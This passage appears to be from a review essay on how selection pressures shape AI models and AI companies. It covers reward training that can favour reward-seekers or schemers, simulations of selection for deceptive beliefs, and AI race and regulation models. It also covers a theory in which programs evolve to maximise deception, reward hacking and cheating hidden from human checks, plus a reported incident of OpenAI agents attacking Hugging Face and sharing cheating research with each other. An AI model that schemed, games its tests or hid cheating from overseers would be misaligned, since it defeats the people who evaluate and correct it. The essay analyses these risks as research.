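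One prediction is that flawed rewards can select against the motive the developer intended. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than one that wants to pass tests. The developer can correct the tests or tell the agent during training that passing them is the goal, so that following instructions earns full reward.

Quite different motives can earn the maximum reward:

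| Motive | Why it earns full reward in training | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It aims at reward directly | It follows whatever seems to determine reward |
| Scheming for a later goal | It needs the model to be deployed | It seeks lasting power when it expects to succeed |
| A patchwork of narrow motives | Together they cover the training tasks | It depends on which motives the new situation triggers |

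Under the replicator equation, selection does not favour any of these motives over another if they earn the same payoff, because the logarithm of the ratio between two types' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. If seeking to be helpful starts with four times the influence of seeking reward and both earn the same, the ratio is still four to one at the end of training. If seeking reward earns 0.05 more, it catches up after 28 units of training time and has 37 times the influence of seeking to be helpful after 100.

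When payoffs are equal or training is short, the outcome therefore depends on the prior, which covers everything apart from rewards that makes a motive likely. Text from the initial training may make helpful behaviour more likely. Scheming is more likely because many long-term goals would lead to it, but a schemer has to work out how each action serves its goal, and training may favour reaching the same answer with less reasoning. Nobody knows how to quantify these influences reliably.

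More observations of the same rewarded behaviour don't help identify a model's motive, because the competing motives would all produce it. Developers need to test models in situations where the motives lead to different actions. They could, for example, credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept even if this led the developer to retrain it, whereas a schemer that recognised the test would refuse. Refusal therefore doesn't prove good motives, and developers who discard every model that accepts may keep the schemers.

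Developers also intervene after release, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. Such interventions add arrows to the graph. Training can also depend on its own history. If training penalises a model the first few times it tries a trick, the model may never discover a subtler version that would have received a higher reward.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the effects of training that rewards only popularity. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

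The model wrote two messages about each item, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice and discarded the other message. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful.

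| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

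Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media rose by less than half a percentage point in both models. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou also checked one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

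The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. For example, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is about 3 more posts in every 100. That is still a lot for a company that publishes millions of posts.

Rejection fine-tuning comes close to literal selection, because the messages form a population, the audience picks the survivors, and the model learns to write more like them. Suppose a share x of messages has some trait and wins a fraction w of its contests against messages without it. Among the chosen messages, the trait's share is

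x + x(1 − x)(2w − 1)

This is one step of the replicator equation with a payoff gap of 2w − 1. If 10% of pitches contain a false claim and such pitches win 60% of the time, false claims appear in 11.8% of the training messages. A model that imitated these messages perfectly would make false claims at that rate.

Direct selection for falsehood does not explain all of El and Zou's results. Even a trait that won every contest could at most double its share in one round. This would have raised Qwen's disinformation on social media from 1.66% to at most 3.29%, but it reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. With 1,024 test articles, these rates exceed the limit by only about 7 and 15 posts, so chance may account for some of the difference. Qwen's sales pitches are further evidence, since misrepresentation rose by two fifths while the model hardly won more often.

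Spillover is a plausible explanation. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, but a trained one advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", a detail that wasn't in the product description. Audiences may have rewarded specific detail, and a model that learns to add detail will sometimes invent it. Selection for short answers similarly produced more errors in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

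Llama produced less disinformation on social media as it grew more popular, so popularity gains don't always bring more falsehood. Comparing the win rates of true and false messages would show whether audiences favoured falsehood directly. Training another model on randomly chosen messages, much like Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control, would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

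### Inheritance through published text

Models can also inherit behaviour without a developer copying any weights, because new models learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this route with a simple text model that predicts each word from the few words before it. In each generation, the model learns from a public collection of text and then replaces part of that collection with its own output.

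If everything the generator writes enters the collection, word frequencies change only by chance, which is called drift. Each word's expected frequency stays the same, but one with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that makes up 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000 words. If the new batch replaces the whole collection, the word never returns. The rarest expressions tend to disappear first, although nothing selects against them. When Riis ran the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, rare word combinations vanished and the text became more generic.

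Selection occurs when people or programs decide what to publish. Suppose a model gives candid advice 30% of the time, but people post its candid replies half as often as its flattering ones. Candour then makes up 18% of the published advice. A new model that learned only from this published advice would be candid 18% of the time, and another round of the same selection would lower that to 10%. Older text written by people would slow the decline.

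Riis proves that the effect on the text depends on the rule for publication. The generators in this part of the analysis can look several words ahead when choosing the next one. If they publish whatever they write, the text loses the longer patterns that made looking ahead useful. A rule that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can preserve those patterns indefinitely. But publishing only finished successes may remove the failed attempts from which a later model could have learned to solve problems.

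This route could matter for flattery, because *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most sycophancy in several open models appeared before training on people's preferences. Choices about which AI-written text to publish could then shape the next models before any rater sees those models. The more general result is that a model trained to predict published text moves towards the patterns in that text, as far as its design and training allow. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like the simple generators.

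### Repeated selection by imperfect tests

Developers also select whole models by building on those that do well in alignment tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates many rounds of this process, in which models with better test scores leave more copies. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal, which measures how good it looks to evaluators, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

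The correlation ρ between signal and value determines how informative the tests are. In Eicher's simplest version, both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, about 10% of all beliefs are harmful despite having a positive signal. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so about a fifth of those are harmful. In the simulations, selection left models with 35% deceptive beliefs when ρ was 0 and none when it was 1. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but had little effect on their final state.

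Tests do worse when harmful beliefs look as good as beneficial ones. Eicher modelled this with three clusters of beliefs. The beneficial and deceptive clusters had the same average signal, and the neutral cluster had a lower one. Selection mainly removed neutral beliefs, so the shares of the other two clusters grew. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. Selection caused only part of this increase, because some beliefs in the other clusters also met the definition of deceptive.

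Mutation, which here replaces some of a model's beliefs with random new ones, helped selection exploit the tests. Under strong selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, moving from the weakest to the strongest selection lowered the models' average true value from −0.058 to −0.083. The decline is small, but evaluators who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models had improved greatly.

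Eicher also tried changing the tests over time. Gradually making evaluators better at recognising value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Revising the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without better evaluators, lowered true value. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

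The beliefs in these simulations are independent of one another, and Eicher chose their distributions without measuring any real AI model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current AI systems. To apply Eicher's model, a developer would need to estimate ρ by comparing test results with behaviour after release. The developer would have to repeat the estimate as AI models changed, because a test that separates good from harmful behaviour in one generation may not do so in the next.

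## Does competition between developers select for safe or hurried development?

Developers who test their models carefully may lose time to rivals who don't. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this competition as a race. They found that it selects for unsafe development across a wide range of risk levels, even where every developer would do better if all were careful. Later models add users and regulators, and show that penalties work only if someone has a reason to impose them.

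### The race and its two thresholds

In the basic model, two developers compete for a large prize, such as dominance of a new market, that takes W rounds of safe development to win. Unsafe development is cheaper and s times as fast, but a developer that always chooses it loses everything with probability p. The developers also share a smaller income in every round.

The model has three types of developer:

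- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

A population of 100 developers race in pairs and copy one another under the Fermi rule, with new types appearing rarely.

If the prize is far larger than the income along the way, we can ignore everything else. Two safe developers finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but finish s times sooner and risk disaster. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so finishing sooner raises them. In units of the prize divided by W, the payoffs are:

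| Payoff to | against a safe developer | against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| a safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| an unsafe developer | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Developers are better off if all are safe when 1/2 is larger than s(1 − p)/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Selection favours the type that earns more when each type makes up half of a large population. Safe developers do so when 1/2 + 0 is larger than s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or

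p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, competition selects the worse outcome. At a risk of 60%, for example, developers earn 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.3 each if all are unsafe, yet unsafe development takes over. Conditional safety doesn't help, because the unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and copying it afterwards can't close the gap.

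Safe development is evolutionarily stable when the risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67% here, but like candour among the trading assistants, it can still be rare. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier draft by the same team, gives an example with a risk of 75% in which the population consisted entirely of unsafe developers 81% of the time.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave unsafe development alone when the risk is below the first threshold. That advice depends on measuring welfare by developers' earnings and treating earlier arrival as a benefit in itself. Counting harm to the public would lower the threshold. If earlier arrival is not counted as a benefit, s no longer appears in the table, and all-safe development is better at any level of risk, although selection favours it only when the risk is above 67%.

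### More racers and longer races

Adding competitors makes the problem worse. When N developers race at once, the first threshold stays the same, but the second becomes

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers and s at 1.5, selection favours safety only when the risk exceeds 94%. One unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

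Han and colleagues find that selection can produce too much caution in very long races, where everyday income matters more than the prize. Suppose two developers share an income of 4 per round, safety costs 1 and nobody monitors them. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk. Unsafe development therefore pays better at risks below 50%, but selection favours conditionally safe developers over unsafe ones from 25% upwards.

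This result depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff table, that a conditionally safe developer faces no risk of disaster even when it copies an unsafe rival for almost the whole race. If it faced the same risk as its rival, selection would favour it only when that risk was above 50%, and the excess caution would disappear. Han and colleagues find the same 50% threshold in an extension where both developers lose everything in a disaster.

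### Who has a reason to enforce the rules?

The race model assumes some chance that an unsafe developer will be caught. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes enforcement a choice. Its model has separate populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to follow safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Individuals copy more successful members of their own population.

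In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so regulators who don't enforce become more common and developers stop complying. A larger fine makes no difference because nobody imposes it. Users adopt the unsafe AI if it is still useful to them, and otherwise don't adopt it.

Paying regulators for each offender they catch helps only partly. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and violations return. In some of the simulations this cycle never ends. If unsafe AI harms its users, the finite populations never develop trust, even with the reward.

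A better solution is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because regulators then have to enforce the rules to receive their funding. In Alalawi and colleagues' example, funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5. When all users are willing to adopt and all developers comply, an enforcing regulator gains 3.5 and a negligent one gains nothing. If enforcement costs 5, regulators no longer benefit from enforcing the rules. Users who insist on good regulation may then lose access to AI that would have been unsafe but still useful.

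Conditional trust requires information, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a fourth population, commentators, who could provide it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when users have to pay to check developers themselves, and define trust as checking less often.

If all developers are safe, users who never check products save money and become more common. An unsafe developer can then keep its customers, so unsafe development returns unless the penalty for it exceeds the extra cost of safety. But a penalty alone may not be enough. When nobody adopts AI, a safe developer pays for safety and sells nothing, so some users have to be willing to try a product and check it. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely adopted AI requires both a large enough penalty and checks that are cheap enough for users to do at least occasionally.

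They also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which users and developers learn from their own experience, and the cost of checking still mattered. The conclusion therefore depends less on the copying rule. But the model takes the penalty as given, so it doesn't solve the problem of motivating regulators.

These models support one conclusion of the original race model, that developers skimp on safety when doing so benefits them and nothing offsets the gain. They don't test its thresholds, because the developers in these models don't race for a prize.

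### People and language models as developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people play a version of the race in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately. The player ahead at the end won 100 units but could lose everything. The probability of losing everything rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

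The researchers compared the results with an evolutionary model that included a fourth type, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. The predictions below use strong selection (β = 2).

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

People were somewhat more careful when the risk was above 10%, but they didn't make the predicted switch to safety at 90%. The model fits much better with β at 0.01 and more frequent mutation, but the researchers chose those values after seeing the data. Exploratory analyses suggest that people responded mainly to their rival's last move and to falling behind; in the model, none of the four types' behaviour depends on who is ahead.

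Language models differ widely in the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) found that the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. An agent can also make a plausible move without understanding the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time.

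In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) assigned language models the roles of user, developer and regulator, with payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model. All three agents in a game ran on either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The table shows the usual outcome of single-round games in which users trusted AI only if the regulator had a good reputation.

| Enforcement | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
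|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Trust and safe AI | Trust and safe AI | Distrust and unsafe AI |
| Expensive | Mostly distrust and unsafe AI | Mostly trust and safe AI | Distrust and unsafe AI |

GPT-4o and Mistral each matched the evolutionary model's prediction at one cost of enforcement but not at the other. Without conditional trust, GPT-4o agents playing users usually distrusted AI, even where the evolutionary model predicts that they would adopt unsafe systems. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so over ten rounds, whereas Mistral's agents mostly remained trusting and compliant.

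Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data, as well as the payoffs, influenced the models' choices. But these departures from the evolutionary prediction don't refute it, because the experiment, like Ying and colleagues' bidding contests, involved no selection. Pham and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison. The experiments are better evidence of how particular language models would act in these roles than of what competition between companies selects for.

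### A few developers who plan ahead

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. They can anticipate their rivals' moves, and laws can bind them. The race model instead has 100 developers who imitate whoever is doing better. How much do its conclusions depend on these assumptions?

Imitation favours safety even less in a smaller population. With the race payoffs and s = 1.5, the earlier formula for finite populations gives a second threshold of 78% for 100 developers and 85% for five, when developers still race in pairs. With only two developers, selection doesn't favour safety at any risk below 100%, because a safe developer always earns less than its unsafe rival. Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect when a single group of six shared the same risk.

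At risks below 67%, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, so even a developer who plans ahead and correctly foresees the outcome chooses it. Above 67%, safety is the best response to a safe rival, so two developers who expect each other to be careful can remain safe at a risk of 70%, where imitation would favour unsafe development. Between 33% and 67%, they would need a binding agreement or a law to stay safe.

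In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) urge the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. In the race model, a developer that holds back unilaterally earns nothing against an unsafe rival. But they also consider losses to all of humanity, which the model's payoffs leave out.

The prize may also be negotiable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and points to alternatives such as shared safety testing and the Windfall Clause, a proposal to distribute extraordinary AI profits more widely. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, a safe developer would earn as much as its unsafe rival in a mixed race. The second threshold would then fall to 33%, matching the first, and competition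 would no longer select the worse outcome.

The modellers defend their work as a way to compare policies. Han and colleagues call their model an "instrument for policy makers", and Alalawi and colleagues describe theirs as a tool for examining the assumptions behind a policy. They add that modelling imitation avoids the assumption that developers are fully rational and have complete information.

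A fine shows where this defence works. Suppose the risk is 50%, s is 1.5 and every unsafe developer pays the fine. In the units of the payoff table, where two safe developers earn 0.5 each, the necessary fine depends on how developers choose:

| How developers choose | Fine needed for safety |
|---|---|
| They plan ahead and expect a safe rival | More than 0.25 |
| They imitate, in a large population | More than 0.31 |
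| They plan ahead and expect an unsafe rival | More than 0.375 |

A substantial fine is better than none under all three assumptions, whether developers imitate or plan. How large the fine should be depends on which they do, as well as on the risk of disaster and the speed advantage. Han and colleagues chose values for the risk and the speed advantage as illustrations and didn't estimate them from real AI projects.

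## What happens to the forecast when new variants are frequent, large or designed?

Han and colleagues' race model, like many of the other models so far, relies on the small-mutation limit, in which new types appear rarely and come from a fixed list. AI development can break both assumptions. A language model can rewrite thousands of prompts in a day, a company can change every copy of its assistant with one update, and engineers can invent behaviour that no analyst had listed. Which new variants appear, and how often, can then matter as much as the payoffs.

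### How rare do new variants have to be?

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, calculated how far the chain's long-run shares are from the true ones. In their model, one of N users at a time reconsiders which of two types to use. The user switches with probability μ regardless of payoffs, and otherwise compares results with a random peer under the Fermi rule. If the two types can't coexist, the chain is accurate when μ is well below 1/(N ln N).

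| Population | 1/(N ln N) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.22% |
| 512 | 0.03% |

These values are only orders of magnitude, and a safe rate can be much lower. For example, with 100 users and no payoff differences, the paper's formulas imply that the population is mixed about a tenth of the time even when μ is 0.01%.

If the two types can coexist, as hawks and doves do, μ must be below roughly e^(−N)/√N, which is about one in two billion for 20 users. The requirement is much milder when selection is so weak that β times N is about 1. Wu and colleagues proved their results for two types and "optimistically speculate" that the milder threshold also holds for more than two if no mixture is stable.

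Modellers often defend the chain by pointing out that it works beyond the strict limit, as Ogbo and colleagues do, citing earlier studies. This defence is reasonable for types that can't coexist, since a rate of 0.01% is small but not vanishing, but it is weaker for types that can. In one of their two games, firms earn more by choosing different technologies, so the milder threshold for types that can't coexist doesn't automatically apply.

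The experiments on language models are well outside these limits. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, each of the 512 users has two "genes", a model and an attitude, and each gene mutates with a probability of 0.25% per generation. This produces about 2.6 mutations per generation, or 0.5% per user, which is 16 times the value in the table. A type whose payoff exceeds another's by a tenth of the possible range needs roughly 250 generations to take over, and about 640 mutations occur in that time. Willis and colleagues simulated the whole population directly, so their results don't depend on the chain, but an analyst couldn't replace their simulation with a chain of six uniform states.

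In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, every replacement agent receives a reworded prompt. If the exact wording defines the type, every copy is a mutant and nothing is inherited, but if the type is "gives short answers", most rewrites may preserve it. The relevant mutation rate is therefore how often a rewrite changes the behaviour the analyst is tracking. A researcher could measure this by rewording prompts many times without selection. If one in twenty rewrites of a prompt for short answers produced long ones, that 5% rate would still be too high for the chain in a population of twenty.

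Frequent mutation can also change which type wins. Imagine trading agents that are either trusting or guarded, plus a few scam agents. Trusting agents earn 1 more than guarded ones when they deal with either of those types, but 6 less when they deal with a scammer. If c is the share of scammers, the trusting agents' advantage is

(1 − c) − 6c = 1 − 7c

which is positive as long as c is below about 14%. Scammers lose customers and would die out if no new ones appeared. Suppose 5% of scam agents disappear each month and new scammers replace some of the other agents. If they replace 0.1% a month, scammers settle at about 2% of the population and trusting agents do better. If they replace 1% a month, scammers settle at about 17% and guarded agents do better, although the payoffs are the same.

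Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) proved in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* that, under weak selection, one condition determines which types are more common than average when mutation is rare, and another does when mutation is frequent. A weighted sum of the two covers every rate in between. An analyst who knows the payoffs but not the mutation rate may therefore be unable to predict which type will be common.

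### How long would the forecast take to come true?

As the market of candid and flattering assistants showed, the chain's long-run shares can describe a period far longer than the forecast period. The wait also depends heavily on the direction of the change. Suppose 100 users all have the same assistant, and a new variant has a constant payoff advantage, with β times that advantage equal to 0.05. The formula for constant advantages gives its chance of taking over as

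(1 − e^(−0.05)) / (1 − e^(−5)) = 4.9%

The same formula with the signs reversed gives the chance that the worse assistant takes over again. If one newcomer appears each month, the average waits are very different:

| Change | Chance per newcomer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| The better assistant replaces the worse | 4.9% | 20 months |
| The worse assistant replaces the better | 0.035% | 240 years |

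The chain's stationary distribution assigns 99.3% of the time to the better assistant, but only over many centuries of unchanging payoffs. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (2015) finds the same pattern in a related model, where large populations jump between stable states only on long timescales. The mixing time is the time a population needs to approach its stationary distribution. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) study it in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* because many biological arguments rely on stationary distributions.

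AI companies replace their models much sooner than that. Payne and Alloui-Cros's 2025 experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5, and Willis and colleagues were using Gemini 3.1 in 2026. For *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) ran a first round of simulations on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the main ones on GPT-6-luna, which had come out in the meantime. A new release can change the list of types and what each type earns. If a major release came every six months, the better assistant in the example would have only a 26% chance of starting its takeover before the next release.

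The 20-month wait also excludes the time a takeover takes. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) explains that in the small-mutation limit, a takeover is effectively instantaneous compared with the wait for new variants. In the example, a successful takeover needs about 150 rounds in which every user compares results with a peer. At one round a week, it would take almost three years, and about 35 newer variants would appear before it finished. For it to finish within a month, each user would have to compare assistants about five times a day.

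A forecaster can still use the fixation probabilities without the stationary distribution. For a five-year forecast, they can help estimate how likely the population is to leave its present state before the payoffs change. This also requires estimates of how often variants appear, how often users compare assistants and how long the payoffs stay the same.

### When AI systems design their successors

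AI systems already help to design later ones, and their designs needn't come from any list. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, develops a theory for this case. It begins with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness with the trait + average change from parent to offspring

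The covariance measures selection, and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures changes caused by mutation and deliberate design. Suppose half of all assistants flatter their users, and flattering assistants leave 1.2 copies each while candid ones leave 0.8. Selection raises the share of flatterers from 50% to 60%. If developers then make a fifth of the flattering copies candid, the share falls by 12 points to 48%, which is lower than where it started even though selection favoured flattery.

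With no mutation, the Price equation implies that average fitness never falls, provided that each type's fitness is fixed. With mutation it can fall, and the fittest type may not even prevail. Biologists call one example the survival of the flattest. A type on a tall, narrow fitness peak reproduces quickly, but small changes ruin most of its offspring. A type on a lower, broader peak has offspring that mostly still work. For peaks shaped like bell curves, Harris gives the long-run growth rate as

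maximum fitness × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits that can vary and ν measures how large mutations are compared with the width of the peak. With two traits, a narrow peak of height 10 and a ν of 1 gives a growth rate of 3.8. A broad peak of height 6 and a ν of 0.1 gives 4.4, so the broad peak wins. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. For AI prompts, the corresponding advantage would belong to instructions that still work after careless rewording.

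Biological mutations are small and reversible, so a population can settle into a steady mix. Harris argues that self-designing AI has no such steady state, because one round of redesign may produce a system with little in common with its parent. Harris therefore models all possible programs as points on an infinite branching tree. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier point. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

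Fitness doesn't have to rise on such a tree. If each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than its parent, people have nothing better to choose and fitness can fall towards zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A triples in its first generation but its descendants multiply by only 1.1 per generation, while program B and all its descendants multiply by 1.5. By the fourth generation, B's descendants outnumber A's by about 5.1 to 4.0. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a line its lineage exponent, and proves that a program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself. Lines with higher exponents gradually crowd out those with lower ones.

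Harris then looks for a condition under which fitness does rise. Under this condition, called η-locking, every program has at least a probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any program on the tree can reach or approach. Locked copies prevent later failures from erasing improvements, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else.

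A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees much less, only that the long-run average growth rate is at least η times the maximum fitness. If η is 10% and the maximum fitness is 2, that minimum is 0.2, at which the population would shrink by 80% per generation. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough to prevent programs with very low fitness from repeatedly making up most of the population.

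Developers could come close to locking by keeping every old model available and unchanged. But this preserves a model's fitness only if fitness depends on the program alone, as it does in Harris's theory. In a game, fitness also depends on the rivals, so a locked candid assistant that thrived among other candid assistants would do badly after its customers' trading partners switched to flatterers. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction, communication and the merging of code from different lines. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't extend to the trading, cooperation and racing games discussed so far.

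Convergence wouldn't guarantee safety either. Harris shows that if the average benefit of a program to people is a bounded and continuous function of its fitness, the expected benefit also converges. But if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, the expected benefit can still be disastrously low even when almost every program is close to the maximum fitness.

### Would objective tests prevent selection for deception?

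Harris applies the theorem to programs that can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. The two contributions to fitness add up, and programs inherit capability and deception independently. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, the population then evolves towards maximum capability and maximum deception. If capability can contribute up to 8 units and deception up to 2, a program can reach the highest total of 10 only with both at their maximum. The size of the reward for deception affects how long this takes but not the outcome.

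The result depends on deception and capability being independent. If each unit of deception reduced a program's capability by two units, for example by using up computing power, the fittest program would not deceive at all. The same would be true if evaluators caught deception often enough that deceiving lowered a program's fitness.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, rather than human judgement. This would remove the direct reward for fooling human evaluators. Harris doesn't test the proposal, and accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria (reward hacking).

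That concession is larger than it looks, because the theorem does not require the second contribution to be deception of people. If a program can raise its score by exploiting flaws in an automated test, independently of its capability, the same proof shows that selection maximises exploitation. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market used an objective criterion, the number of tokens, and accuracy still collapsed.

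Deception of people could also return indirectly. Suppose cheating on a test adds 1 unit to a program's fitness, and people remove any program they catch, which lowers its fitness by 3 units. If they catch open cheats half the time, open cheating loses 0.5 units on average. If they catch concealed cheats only a tenth of the time, concealed cheating gains 0.7. Selection then favours programs that hide their cheating from people, even though people never score them. Removing all human checks would remove this pressure, but people would then have no chance of finding the cheats.

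Agents tried to cheat on a task with an objective answer in one incident that Chassang discusses. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on an assigned hacking challenge whose goal was to obtain a secret code called a flag. According to the investigation that Chassang quotes, one agent gave another its unfinished research on cheating, although it believed that the scoring would not accept one of its methods. The incident doesn't show whether selection favours such behaviour, but it suggests that developers can't assume objective scoring leaves nothing to exploit.

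Objective tests are most useful where the test is close to the real goal, as with a computer-checked proof. They are less useful for behaviour such as candid personal advice, where every existing test relies on someone's judgement.

### Which outcomes can new variants reach?

When a game has several stable outcomes, the variants that arise help determine which outcomes a population can reach. André, in *Evolutionary parsimony*, argues that biological evolution can reach very few of them. Mutations with small effects are much more common than large ones, so when several mutants could invade a population, the one closest to the present type usually appears first. André turns this into the rule that, at each step, the nearest type that earns more than the residents takes over.

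In the ultimatum game, for example, one player offers a share of a resource and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing low offers can be part of a stable outcome, because it forces the first player to be generous. But a responder that refuses only low offers needs some way of assessing them, which a responder that accepts everything doesn't need. If responders start out treating all offers alike, a mutant that accepts everything requires a smaller change and earns at least as much, so it always comes first and evolution never reaches the selective responder. By the same argument, evolution doesn't produce animals that cooperate only on particular rounds of a repeated game, even though such patterns can be stable once everyone follows them.

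André contrasts this with an engineer, who can design a decision-making device from scratch and so faces the full range of possible outcomes. An AI developer can write a single line telling a negotiating agent to refuse any offer below 40%. Developers can therefore reach cooperative outcomes that gradual evolution would miss, but also harmful ones. For instance, a company could program its agents to cooperate only with agents carrying its own label. A forecast based on small steps is more plausible where variants come from minor rewording or fine-tuning than where people write new rules.

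A change can also be large because it affects many users at once. In the earlier market of 100 candid or flattering assistants, with β at 0.1, a single candid newcomer has a 1 in 36,000 chance of taking over. If a company with 80 of the 100 users made its assistant candid in one update, the chance of a candid takeover would rise to about 79%. The payoffs would be the same, but the update would put the candid share above the two-thirds threshold. A forecaster needs to know how users are distributed among companies, because one company's decision may cause a shift that would take thousands of years through selection.

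Mutation can also eliminate a successful type that is much easier to lose than to regain. Suppose careful prompts leave 1.2 copies for every copy of a careless prompt, but each rewrite turns a careful prompt into a careless one with probability μ. In a very large population, careful prompts can persist only if 1.2 × (1 − μ) is greater than 1, so μ must be below about 17%. If no rewrite can restore careful prompts, chance events eventually eliminate them from a finite population even when μ is lower, as *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains for genes.

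### What happens when language models rewrite their own rules?

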